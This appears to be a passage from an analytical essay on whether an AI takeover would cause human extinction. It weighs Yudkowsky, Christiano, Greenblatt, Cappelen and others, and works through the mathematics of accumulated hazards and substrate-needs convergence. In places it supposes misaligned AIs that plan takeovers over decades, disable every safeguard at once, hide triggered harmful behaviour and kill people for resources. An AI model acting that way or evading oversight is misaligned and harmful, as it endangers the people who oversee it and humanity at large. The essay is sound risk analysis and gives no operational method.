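An AI that no longer needed or feared people might still kill them for resources. A popular reply is that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no need for Earth. The cost of leaving Earth its sunlight is easy to calculate. Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², while the Sun's light at Earth's distance d is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². With R at 6,400 km and d at 150 million km, Earth's share is

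πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI with a Dyson sphere would lose that much of its income by leaving a gap for Earth.

Yudkowsky did the same calculation in 2024 and drew the opposite conclusion. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his wealth is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't, because he has no reason to. Similarly, an AI that gets nothing from the gap does slightly better by closing it. Arnault does give money to charity, but to causes he has chosen. Yudkowsky's point is that giving depends almost entirely on what the giver wants and very little on how wealthy they are.

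He also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight. Economists use the principle of comparative advantage to show that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the principle assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that what the weaker country can sell is worth more than its land. When cars arrived, people could have kept employing horses at some wage, but that wage often wouldn't have paid for the horses' hay. Soares similarly argues that a sufficiently capable AI would rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

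Some AIs might be content with much less than all the sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. So modest AIs might not be the last ones built. But this argument applies less well once an AI has taken over, because that AI then decides what gets built next.

His argument is valid for an AI that has no reason at all to keep people alive, but people disagree about how likely such an AI is.

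### Caring a little

Let c be the share of everything the AI values that it would lose by sparing humanity, and let w be the value it puts on human survival, measured the same way. The AI spares people if w is greater than c. Yudkowsky argues that if w is zero, the AI won't spare people however small c is, as long as c is above zero. Christiano replies that c is so small that almost any concern for people would exceed it.

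He estimates that the AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by keeping humans alive, mostly through delay. Very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect, which he considers a more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere. Keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month, which would matter very little if its expansion into space goes on for billions of years.

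Christiano points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, which is about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, on strangers, and on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks AI systems are likely to have messy preferences too, and that there are many ways they could come to care slightly about the civilization that made them. AIs might also spare people in case another powerful civilization would reward them for it. He can imagine the chance that an AI cares a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

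Soares disagrees about how easily an AI would come to care. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of them. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise change it by removing the suffering of wild animals.

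He is less certain about the outcome than his slogan-like conclusions suggest. In the same exchange, he says he isn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future, for example in an alien zoo. He says he hasn't thought much about it because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. But he also says he sees no plausible future for humanity that doesn't pass through something he would count as death.

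Shulman objects that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them this is almost certain needs good grounds. In September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a LessWrong post meant to restart the debate, said that it still felt unresolved.

If sparing people would take an AI as few resources as Christiano argues, a slight preference for people to be gone would also be enough to decide whether they survive. An AI might want Earth in particular as a data centre, or not like humans very much.

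His case also depends on the AI being patient. The AI in the last section that waited 20 years to attack had a yearly discount factor of 0.99. With that discount factor, delaying everything an AI expects by a month reduces the total value by about 0.08%, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. So an AI could be patient enough to plan a takeover over decades but too impatient to wait a month for the sake of people it cared about only slightly.

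### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, counting only extinction caused by the takeover within 300 years, and expects about half of all living people to die.

He considers it about 85% likely that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. Even then, there is about a 20% chance that it isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or never get round to acting on such a minor priority. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, for small motivations that exist and suffice. He adjusts this upward a little because some AIs might care a lot about people, and others might not want fast industrial growth. His final figures are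 these:

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and securing power | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

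Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and the result is very sensitive to his 85% estimate. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought that if developers were good enough at alignment to make an AI care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. With 15% in place of 85%, the 68% falls to 12%, and industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone.

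In an earlier comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33% chance of extinction if a takeover happens. He later added that both now seemed notably less likely to him.

No experiment has measured how much a victorious AI would care about the people it had defeated, so these figures are mostly careful guesses. On Greenblatt's estimate, the chance of extinction by this route would be only about 25% even if the first four steps were certain. Anyone who forecasts near-certain extinction has to be almost sure both that the AI won't care about people enough to spare them and that nothing else will restrain it.

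Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between 10% and 90% should change what people do about AI very much, because humanity would lose its future in a takeover either way. That is a reason to prevent takeovers, but it doesn't make extinction any more likely.

### Many AIs, some of them aligned

The scenarios so far have involved a single AI, or a group of similar ones, holding all the power. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that aligned systems might protect humanity from misaligned ones. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues consider what happens if there are many superintelligent AIs and some are aligned.

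Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, and people survive only if it is aligned, they have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned. If the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones should end up with about 30% of the resources and can use them to keep people alive. Any cautious person would prefer getting that share for certain to a 30% chance of getting everything.

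Aligned AIs would need only a small share of the Sun's output to keep humans alive. If they controlled 1% of it, they would have about 20 million times as much light as Earth receives, and could trade with the other AIs to leave a gap in their solar collectors so that sunlight still reaches Earth.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why the model might fail. One is that making an AI safe may also make it less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. The tax would weaken the aligned AIs' bargaining position, but it would have to be enormous to threaten human survival. If each aligned AI had half the bargaining power of a misaligned one, their share would fall from 30% to about 18%.

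Conflict between AIs is more serious. Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster hardly increases the total resources available to the AIs, but it can give one of them a much larger share. An AI that delays by a month in such a race could lose much more than a billionth of its future resources, so even one that likes people might sacrifice them to avoid losing. Soares expects less conflict because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly.

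Misaligned AIs might still find it easy to destroy humanity, even with aligned ones around. People are much more fragile than machines, and an engineered disease doesn't require a large share of the world's resources. The aligned AIs could threaten to retaliate. Cappelen and colleagues say that deterrence works between states because each can seriously hurt the other, and that humans probably couldn't seriously hurt a superintelligence. Aligned AIs of similar strength to the misaligned ones might be able to.

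The model also works only if the AIs' chances of being aligned are at least partly independent. If a few companies train them all by similar methods, a 30% chance of alignment might mean a 30% chance that they are all aligned and a 70% chance that none are. Many AIs would then protect people no better than one. Misaligned AIs could settle their conflicts with each other and leave humanity out of the agreement, much as rival European empires divided up other people's land.

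### How a longer period changes the odds

Greenblatt stops counting after 300 years. Over a longer period, some of the dangers grow and others shrink.

The risk that an AI kills people because it sees them as a threat is probably greatest early on, when its control is insecure. As its lead grows, people become less of a threat and guarding them takes fewer resources, though a new rival AI could make its control insecure again. But people also become less useful to it, so an AI that at first spared them because it needed their labour would lose that reason within decades, perhaps sooner.

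Industrial side effects would also do much of their damage early, because rapid growth could boil the oceans long before the AI ran out of room in the solar system. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight concern for people might let this happen and keep them in shelters, which would take fewer resources than saving the planet. They would survive the expansion but would depend on the AI's machines for air and food while they lived there. Deaths of this kind wouldn't require the deliberate aim or the secrecy that RAND considers necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also argue that catastrophe doesn't require an explicit intention to harm humanity.

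Demand for resources could keep growing for much longer. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that this mass can be used for computing. If an AI wanted to take the Sun apart, leaving Earth as it is would mean giving up the whole star instead of 4.5 parts in ten billion of its light. That is almost everything available to an AI confined to the solar system, but only about one part in a hundred billion for an AI that has spread across a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The share of its resources that an AI would give up by leaving Earth alone might therefore rise steeply and later fall again.

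The AI could still keep people alive without preserving the Sun. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts. Even if growing their food and running their habitats took a thousand times as much power, the total would be about two parts in a trillion of the Sun's present output. An AI that cared a little about people could spare that much at every stage, but one that didn't care would have no more reason to supply it than to leave the gap.

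In either case, people survive only if the decision to spare them lasts through every upgrade and every transfer of power to a new system. Advanced agents' tendency to protect their goals, usually cited as a danger, would help here, because an AI that cared slightly about people would try to stay that way. But an AI might not do much to protect a very minor goal, and one that kept people only for some practical purpose would have no reason to keep them once that purpose was gone.

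People might also spread beyond Earth in that time. Settlements on other planets would make a pandemic or a ruined climate much less likely to kill everyone. But they would offer little protection from an AI that already controlled the solar system, because people could settle only where it let them, and its machines could get there first. Shulman thinks an AI could leave humanity a small share of space to grow into while giving up little. If it did, and the settlements became able to support and defend themselves, human survival would depend less on the AI continuing to spare people.

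## When small risks add up to near-certainty

Greenblatt's 25% is for a single takeover. Over thousands of years, people may have to live alongside many generations of AI systems, and even a small risk from each could make extinction very likely. Someone who argues this way has to show that the risk never falls far enough to keep the total low, but doesn't have to show that any particular AI will probably seek power or would probably win.

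### Why safeguards might fail in the end

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this argument against the hope that people can keep detecting and disabling dangerous AI systems for thousands of years.

They begin with what they call bottlenecking, the idea that every safeguard depends on something that can fail, which limits how reliable the safeguard can be. A company might put a person in charge of any AI that runs weapons or power stations, but the person may not notice what the AI is doing. A shutdown switch may not work. Regulators, programmers who write monitoring software, and tools that detect when an AI is lying can also fail.

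That limit matters because surviving for thousands of years requires near-perfect safety across many AI systems, in different places and under different kinds of supervision. The systems also keep getting more powerful, and a safeguard that worked on one generation may not work on the next. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024), an earlier paper that shares two authors with *AI Survival Stories*, calls this the perfection barrier and compares it to darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again, but causing damage doesn't take that kind of precision.

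Both papers argue that even if more powerful AI is also better at making AI safe, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate. Safety may be ahead most of the time, but new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. The earlier paper compares this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where one lapse is enough for a disaster even if Superman is usually the stronger.

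Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that a safe situation would last. If today's AI systems are safe, developers will build more powerful ones, and they may give up a little control for a lot more power. The philosophers doubt that a ban would last either. Disasters have turned people against technologies before, as the Hindenburg crash did with airships in 1937, but none of their examples has held back a technology for a thousand years. That is weak evidence, since no ban that followed the Hindenburg crash could be a thousand years old yet.

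These are good reasons to think the risk won't be zero, but they don't tell us how large it is. The philosophers' own pessimist puts it at 66% over a few thousand years.

One premise of the 2024 paper is that a safety failure is certain. The paper compares safety measures to chalk for a climber who is sure to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up, and safety measures might similarly delay the first serious AI failure until AI is powerful enough to do much more harm. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne count any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more as a failure. It is much easier to believe that such an event will happen eventually than that everyone will die, and a disaster on that scale might lead governments to restrict AI before it could do worse.

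### A perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy made a simpler version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he compared controlling a superintelligence to perpetual motion and said it would take a "perpetual safety machine". Developers might do a good job with the next few models, but the systems would keep improving, rewriting themselves and interacting with people who want to misuse them. Someone whose password is stolen can get a new one, but there is no second chance after extinction, so he thinks the software would have to be free of bugs from the start and stay that way for a hundred years or more.

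*Why They Disagree* separates Yampolskiy's argument into premises, two of which explain why he doesn't expect mathematical proof to solve the problem. The first is that proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the software changes itself. The second is that a self-modifying AI could store parts of its code outside whatever anyone had checked. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that we can hope at best for safer AI, never 100% safe AI, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

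The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it seems. The laws of physics rule out a machine that runs forever without a source of energy, so every attempt to build one is certain to fail. Yampolskiy's premises imply only that an AI could fail in any given year. If the chance of failure shrinks quickly enough from year to year, the AI may have a good chance of never failing.

A bug also need not cause extinction. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI destroying civilization. Yampolskiy agreed, but said the damage grows with what a system can do. That is a reason to worry more about faults in powerful systems, but even a system that could kill everyone might have many faults that would never lead it to do so.

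Yampolskiy told Fridman that people can keep up "for a while" but not indefinitely, because defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. If he is right, disaster will come eventually, which is a weaker claim than his forecast for the next hundred years. For accumulated risk to make extinction 99.9% likely within a century, the chance would have to be about 6.7% every year. Perfect safety is impossible, but that is no reason to think the yearly risk is so high.

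### When the total stays below certainty

The hazard is the chance of extinction in a given century, provided humanity has survived until then. If the hazards in successive centuries are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N).

If every hazard is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if the infinite sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite, and zero otherwise. This is because when h is small, 1 − h is very close to e⁻ʰ, so multiplying the survival chances is like adding the hazards in the exponent.

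Three patterns show how different the results can be:

| Hazard | Extinction within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every century | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| 10% in the first century, then half as much each century | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 1/n in century n, starting with the second | 90% | 99% | Certain |

With a constant hazard of 1%, extinction becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 years and reaches 99% after about 46,000.

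When the hazard starts at 10% and halves every century, all the hazards add up to only 20%. More than half of the danger comes in the first century, and almost none remains after 1,000 years.

The last pattern is the surprising one, because the hazard falls towards zero and extinction is still certain. Humanity faces a hazard of 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth, so its chance of surviving is

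1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

which shrinks to nothing as N grows. If the hazard in century n were 1/n² instead, again starting with the second, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving forever. So it isn't enough to show that the danger will decline. It has to decline fast enough.

But extinction can be certain eventually and still be unlikely for a very long time. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards is still infinite, so extinction is eventually certain, but the chance that it happens within a billion years is only about 15%.

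For a forecast with a definite period, the size of the hazard matters more than whether it ever reaches zero. These are the constant hazards that would make extinction 99% likely:

| Forecast period | Hazard needed in every century |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 37% |
| 3,000 years | 14% |
| 10,000 years | 4.5% |
| 100,000 years | 0.46% |

Over the few thousand years that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider, only substantial hazards add up to near-certainty. Hazards of 1% or less take tens of thousands of years to do so, and it is hard to say anything useful about what AI or humanity would be like that far ahead.

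For small yearly risks to add up to near-certain extinction, they also have to be risks of extinction, not just of AI takeover. Even if they made a takeover certain eventually, a lasting takeover would happen only once. If it had a 25% chance of killing everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction from it would still be 25%. Survivors would face further risks, but those would depend on the AIs in charge, so the earlier rate of safeguard failures would be a poor guide to them.

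### Risks that go together

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that small risks tend to accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated. How much they accumulate depends heavily on how correlated they are.

If 100 AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If the only danger is a fatal flaw in a design that all 100 share, the chance is 1%, because either all of them are dangerous or none are. If half of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw and the other half is independent, the chance is about 40%.

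The same is true over time. Suppose developers keep using one method of training AI, and the main danger is that it doesn't work. People may die early on if it fails, but later centuries are safer than they looked at the start if it works. The product formula still applies, because each hazard is calculated given that humanity has survived so far, but the later hazards will be lower than the first one.

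Correlation between safeguards has the opposite effect. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of what people would need to live away from Earth, gives the example of two machines that do the same vital job and each break down once in ten years on average. Both will be broken at the same time about once in 2,600 years if repairs take a week, or about once in 18,000 years if they take a day. So unreliable parts can make up a very reliable system, which partly answers the worry about bottlenecks.

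It works only if the machines break down independently. Two machines with the same power supply, software or staff could easily fail together. A misaligned AI would be an especially bad common cause of failure, because it could look for a way to disable every safeguard at once. To survive many imperfect AI systems, people would therefore want safeguards that fail for different reasons, and would need at least some that a clever AI couldn't defeat all together.

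### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential security, a state in which "existential risk is low and stays low" and the combined risk over time is small. His figures cover more than extinction, because he also counts a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilization never recovers as existential risks.

*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the main passages from the book. Ord describes the risk that humanity can take over its whole future as a budget, which each generation should use sparingly. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

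According to the post, the risk doesn't have to keep falling if the period has a natural end. If humanity could last at most a trillion years, for example because the last stars died, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1%.

Ord gives two reasons to think a steady fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some achievements, such as good institutions or a better understanding of the dangers, reduce the risk in many centuries at once, so people wouldn't have to work harder each century. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent, so once humanity had learned to live with them all, there would be no new ones to manage.

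### Would the dangerous period end?

Ord's hopes depend on a version of the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, risk is high now because technology has given people the means to destroy themselves, but it will drop to a low level if they survive the next few centuries. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the hypothesis is probably false.

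The chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, 33% for five, 11% for ten and about 1% for 20. A long enough dangerous period could therefore make extinction nearly certain, even if the risk fell to zero afterwards.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect an early end to the period of high risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord lists virtues that humanity as a whole might acquire, including patience and unity, but Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. The government of a country with at least 5% of the world's people, such as India or China, would be looking after at most 20 times as many people if it began to act for everyone instead of only its own citizens. He thinks that would help, but not nearly enough. He also doubts that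 voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

Another hope is that people will settle other planets. Thorstad grants that this would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. And settlements wouldn't soon be far enough away to be safe from a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

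The best argument, in Thorstad's view, comes from economics. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled existential risk at time t as

δ_t = δ × C_t^ε × H_t^−β,

where C is what people consume, H is what they produce to keep themselves safe, and δ, ε and β are constants. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, one more purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense for them to put more of their work into safety. Aschenbrenner proved that, under a range of conditions, the best plan eventually drives the risk down exponentially. That is fast enough for the sum of the hazards to be finite.

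Thorstad has several doubts about the proof. People who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology rather than consumption. Safety work can also create dangers, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Finally, the proof assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but each real country would prefer to let others pay for everyone's safety.

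A newer paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), deals with technology more directly. They argue that once any risky technology exists, halting development still leaves some risk. Further development can lower that risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making a planner willing to pay more for safety. They find that risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero. But a group of rival governments is not a single planner, so Thorstad's worry about real countries remains.

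Other assumptions can make extinction certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model of a world run by transformative AI. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. As consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises linearly, so its sum over time is infinite and extinction is certain. In another version, the hazard levels off at a maximum, but extinction is still certain unless that maximum is zero. Both results depend on the assumption that nobody, including the AIs running the world, reduces existential risk.

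Thorstad's criticisms give good reason not to count on existential security, but they don't show that it won't happen. He argues against people who think risk is very high now and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, and one way to accept his argument is to conclude that present risk is lower than they think. He also leaves aside the possibility of AI itself ending the dangerous period, for example if one system came to govern the world and could manage the other risks. Someone who is almost certain of extinction needs a reason to think none of these routes to safety will work.

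### Danger that comes and goes

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's point about fluctuation may look like such a reason, because if periods of danger keep returning, the risk never becomes permanently low.

However, existential security is possible even if the hazard sometimes rises, as long as the sum of the hazards over all centuries stays small enough. Suppose the only risk comes from one bad century in every ten, with a hazard of 5%. Extinction is then 40% likely within 10,000 years and certain eventually. But if each bad century is half as dangerous as the previous one, the chance of extinction over all time is just under 10%.

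The bad periods might also become rarer without becoming milder. If they came only in the 10th, 100th and 1,000th centuries, and so on, each with a 5% risk of extinction, humanity would be certain to die out eventually. But it would face only seven of them in the first billion years, and its chance of dying out in that time would be about 30%.

The argument from fluctuation therefore needs a further claim, that dangerous periods will keep coming often enough and won't shrink. The real disagreement between Ord and the argument's defenders is over this claim. Cappelen and his co-authors expect AI to keep gaining abilities that existing safeguards can't handle, while Ord thinks technology might reach a ceiling.

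Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the situation that causes it. For example, people face a state risk from asteroids for as long as they live on only one planet. A step risk comes from moving from one situation to another. If the danger from AI is mostly a step risk, the total risk depends on the number of dangerous steps, not on how many centuries pass. With a 5% chance of extinction at each step, ten steps would make extinction 40% likely and 20 steps 64%. It would take 90 steps to reach 99%.

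Nobody knows how many steps there would be. AI systems could gain many new abilities in a few decades, so a large number of steps wouldn't have to take long. But later steps might be less dangerous than earlier ones if people have had practice or if trustworthy AIs do most of the checking.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Each calculation so far has assumed a known pattern of hazards. Someone unsure which pattern is right has to work out the chance of extinction under each one and then average the results.

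For example, someone might be 75% confident that the hazard will stay at 1% a century, and 25% confident that humanity faces one century with a 10% risk and is safe ever after. Their probabilities of extinction would be:

| Forecast period | If the hazard stays at 1% | If safety follows one dangerous century | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 9.6% | 10% | 9.7% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | 10% | 50% |
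| No limit | 100% | 10% | 77.5% |

Even with unlimited time, this person isn't close to certain that humanity will die out. They think there is a 25% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 90% chance of reaching it if it is, which leaves a 22.5% chance of surviving forever. To be 99% sure of extinction, they would have to lower the 25% to about 1.1% or less. To be 99.9% sure, they would have to lower it to about 0.11%.

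This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from unlimited time that extinction is nearly certain. The arguments about bottlenecks and fluctuation might well persuade someone that lasting safety is unlikely. It would take much more to make them 99% sure it won't happen, since that is a prediction about every technology and form of government that might ever exist.

When you are unsure how large a constant hazard is, averaging the possible values first overstates the long-run risk of extinction. Suppose you think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% in every century or 10% in every century. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years at the lower hazard and almost no chance at the higher one, so the probability of extinction is about 55%. Using the average hazard of about 5% would instead give 99.4%.

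Averaging also makes a constant hazard appear to fall over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents' failures on long tasks and traces the idea to 1970s demography. In a population where some people are frailer than others, the frail tend to die first, so the average death rate falls even if nobody's own risk changes.

The person who is 75% confident in the constant hazard should start by putting the chance of extinction in the next century at 3.25%. If humanity is still there after 10,000 years, they should put it at about 0.55%, and after 50,000 years at about 0.02%. Apart from the drop after the first century in the safe pattern, the hazard stays the same under both patterns. After that drop, the estimate keeps falling because survival makes the safe pattern much more likely.

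A short record of survival proves much less. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* uses a standard statistical rule for events that have never happened. After E years without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/E, assuming that risk is constant. Ten safe years therefore rule out only risks above about 30% a year. Showing that the risk is below 1% a century would take 30,000 safe years by this rule.

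So a few decades with superintelligent AI and without a disaster couldn't show that humanity was safe for the long term, but they could count against some of the most pessimistic forecasts. If superintelligence brought a constant risk large enough to make extinction 99.9% likely within a century, the same rule would exclude that risk after about 43 years without a disaster. This test could miss a risk that grew over time, or an AI that was waiting for a better chance.

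### Other causes of extinction

Over very long periods, something other than AI could kill humanity first. If people die out in a nuclear war or a pandemic, AI can't kill them later.

Suppose AI has a constant hazard a and all other causes together have a constant hazard b. With no time limit, extinction is certain, but the chance that AI is the cause is

a / (a + b).

If AI is twice as dangerous as everything else combined, the probability that AI is the cause of extinction is two-thirds. For that probability to be 99%, AI would have to be 99 times as dangerous as everything else combined.

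Other causes of extinction also reduce the chance that AI kills everyone within a fixed period, because one of them may do so first. If AI poses a 1% risk of extinction per century and there are no other risks, the chance that it kills everyone within 10,000 years is 63%. If other causes add 0.5% per century, the total chance of extinction in that period rises to 78%, but the chance that AI causes it falls to 52%.

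Natural disasters alone don't change the figures much. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord points out that humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction must be below about one in 1,000 a century. If the risk from AI were 1% a century and natural disasters were the only other risk, AI would be the eventual cause of extinction at least 91% of the time.

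Human causes are harder to dismiss. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say there is a serious risk, over thousands of years, that nations will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. In the original paper, they suggest subtracting the chance that something else destroys humanity from the overall figure, but leave the calculation to the reader. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists ignoring such background risks as one of the errors that make preventing a catastrophe look more valuable than it is, since humanity may survive one danger and then die of another.

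The hazards may also affect each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that advanced AI might make other kinds of destruction less likely. If AI cut the hazard from all other causes from 0.5% to 0.1% a century while the hazard from AI stayed at 1%, the probability that AI would be the eventual cause of extinction would rise from 67% to 91%. But humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would also rise, from 22% to 33%.

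## Arguments that machines would displace humans over centuries

A danger can last for centuries only if its cause does. One AI's plan might not last that long, since the AI could change its goals or lose its position. Competition is more likely to last. If many machines and institutions compete, the ones that spread fastest will become more common whatever their goals, and these may do better without people.

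Instrumental convergence is a claim about what an agent has reason to do, whereas this kind of displacement would work more like antibiotic resistance. No bacterium tries to become resistant, but the drug kills the others and the resistant ones multiply. Many objections to instrumental convergence concern what an AI would want and how much it would sacrifice to get it, so they don't apply here. This kind of displacement depends instead on how AI systems vary, how faithfully they copy themselves and what determines which copies last.

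### Substrate-needs convergence

The most extreme argument of this kind comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor. An AI's substrate is the physical material it runs on. They argue that machines will end up serving the needs of that material, whatever goals people gave them. Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, summarized the argument in nine steps, which reduce to five:

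1. Machines become able to maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and they persist.
2. Variants that are better at maintaining and spreading themselves become more common.
3. Machines need different physical conditions from the ones people need.
4. No controller can detect and correct all the harmful effects of the machines.
5. The machines therefore make Earth uninhabitable for people and all other biological life.

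Supporters of the theory differ in how much they claim. Petillo aims only to show that it is plausible, and says that showing it to be likely or proven would take a very different kind of support. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, claims that it is impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of a dialogue by Landry, similarly concludes that any attempt to use such AI will eventually end all carbon-based life on the planet.

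### Machines that can do without people

The argument applies only to what Ellen, in *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, calls fully autonomous AI, which keeps learning and keeps itself going without people or other organic life. It would have to run mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories as well as data centres. Ellen doesn't expect this in the next few years. He also reports an argument by Igor Krawczuk that it may never happen, because the supply chains would cost too much and owners can't lay off machines in a downturn. Krawczuk argues that companies would keep human workers, who heal, feed themselves locally and adapt to surprises, and would use machine learning to weaken their bargaining position.

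Those costs could fall, and a government might pay for an automated economy for military reasons. But the first premise makes the conclusion conditional, like Yudkowsky and Soares's. Any timeline for extinction starts only when machines no longer need people.

### Selection inside a single AI

Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient system has to keep making new parts. The parts and the code they carry differ slightly, and some variants will be better than others at getting maintained and copied. Ellen argues that anyone who denies this must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage.

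Some readers objected that evolution needs competitors, and that a single superintelligence would have none. Ellen answers that such an AI would itself be a changing population of parts and programs. Petillo compares the process to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that start to multiply out of control, but some escape and kill the body.

Cancer shows that selection can happen inside one organism, but a tumour harms its host, and a superintelligence would have strong reason to remove anything similar. Ellen therefore adds that the dangerous variants need not harm the AI. They could help the whole system grow at people's expense, much as useful gut bacteria help their host. Safety controls that people installed would then be like a faulty immune system that kills those bacteria, and systems without such controls would do better.

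This step in the argument explains why an AI's defences against ordinary malfunctions might not protect people. But it assumes that growth determines which parts survive. If a central controller chooses what to build, it can scrap a part that grows too much.

### Can error correction keep up?

Computers already copy software almost perfectly. *To evolve or not to evolve*, an engineering paper on self-replicating machines, proposes error-correcting codes to prevent such machines from evolving.

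Ellen accepts that a single flipped bit is easy to repair by comparing it with a stored copy. Errors of meaning are harder to repair. A filter that only searches for the word "kill" can't distinguish a sentence about a film or a vote against a new law from one about a murder. A neural network can hide a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An AI that never stops learning has no fixed master copy to check it against.

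Whether this defeats control depends on rates. Suppose that in each generation a harmful variant makes a fraction s more copies of itself than its rivals do, and that checks remove a fraction d of those copies. It spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1.

Even with a 3% advantage, the variant dies out if checks catch 5% of its copies in each generation. So people could still be safe if the fourth premise is true, because a controller that removes dangerous variants faster than they multiply doesn't have to correct every harmful effect.

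Ellen replies that the checks would themselves favour variants they can't detect. If d is zero, a variant with a 3% advantage grows from one in a trillion to half the population in about 935 generations. That takes 18 years if a generation lasts a week and 935 years if it lasts a year.

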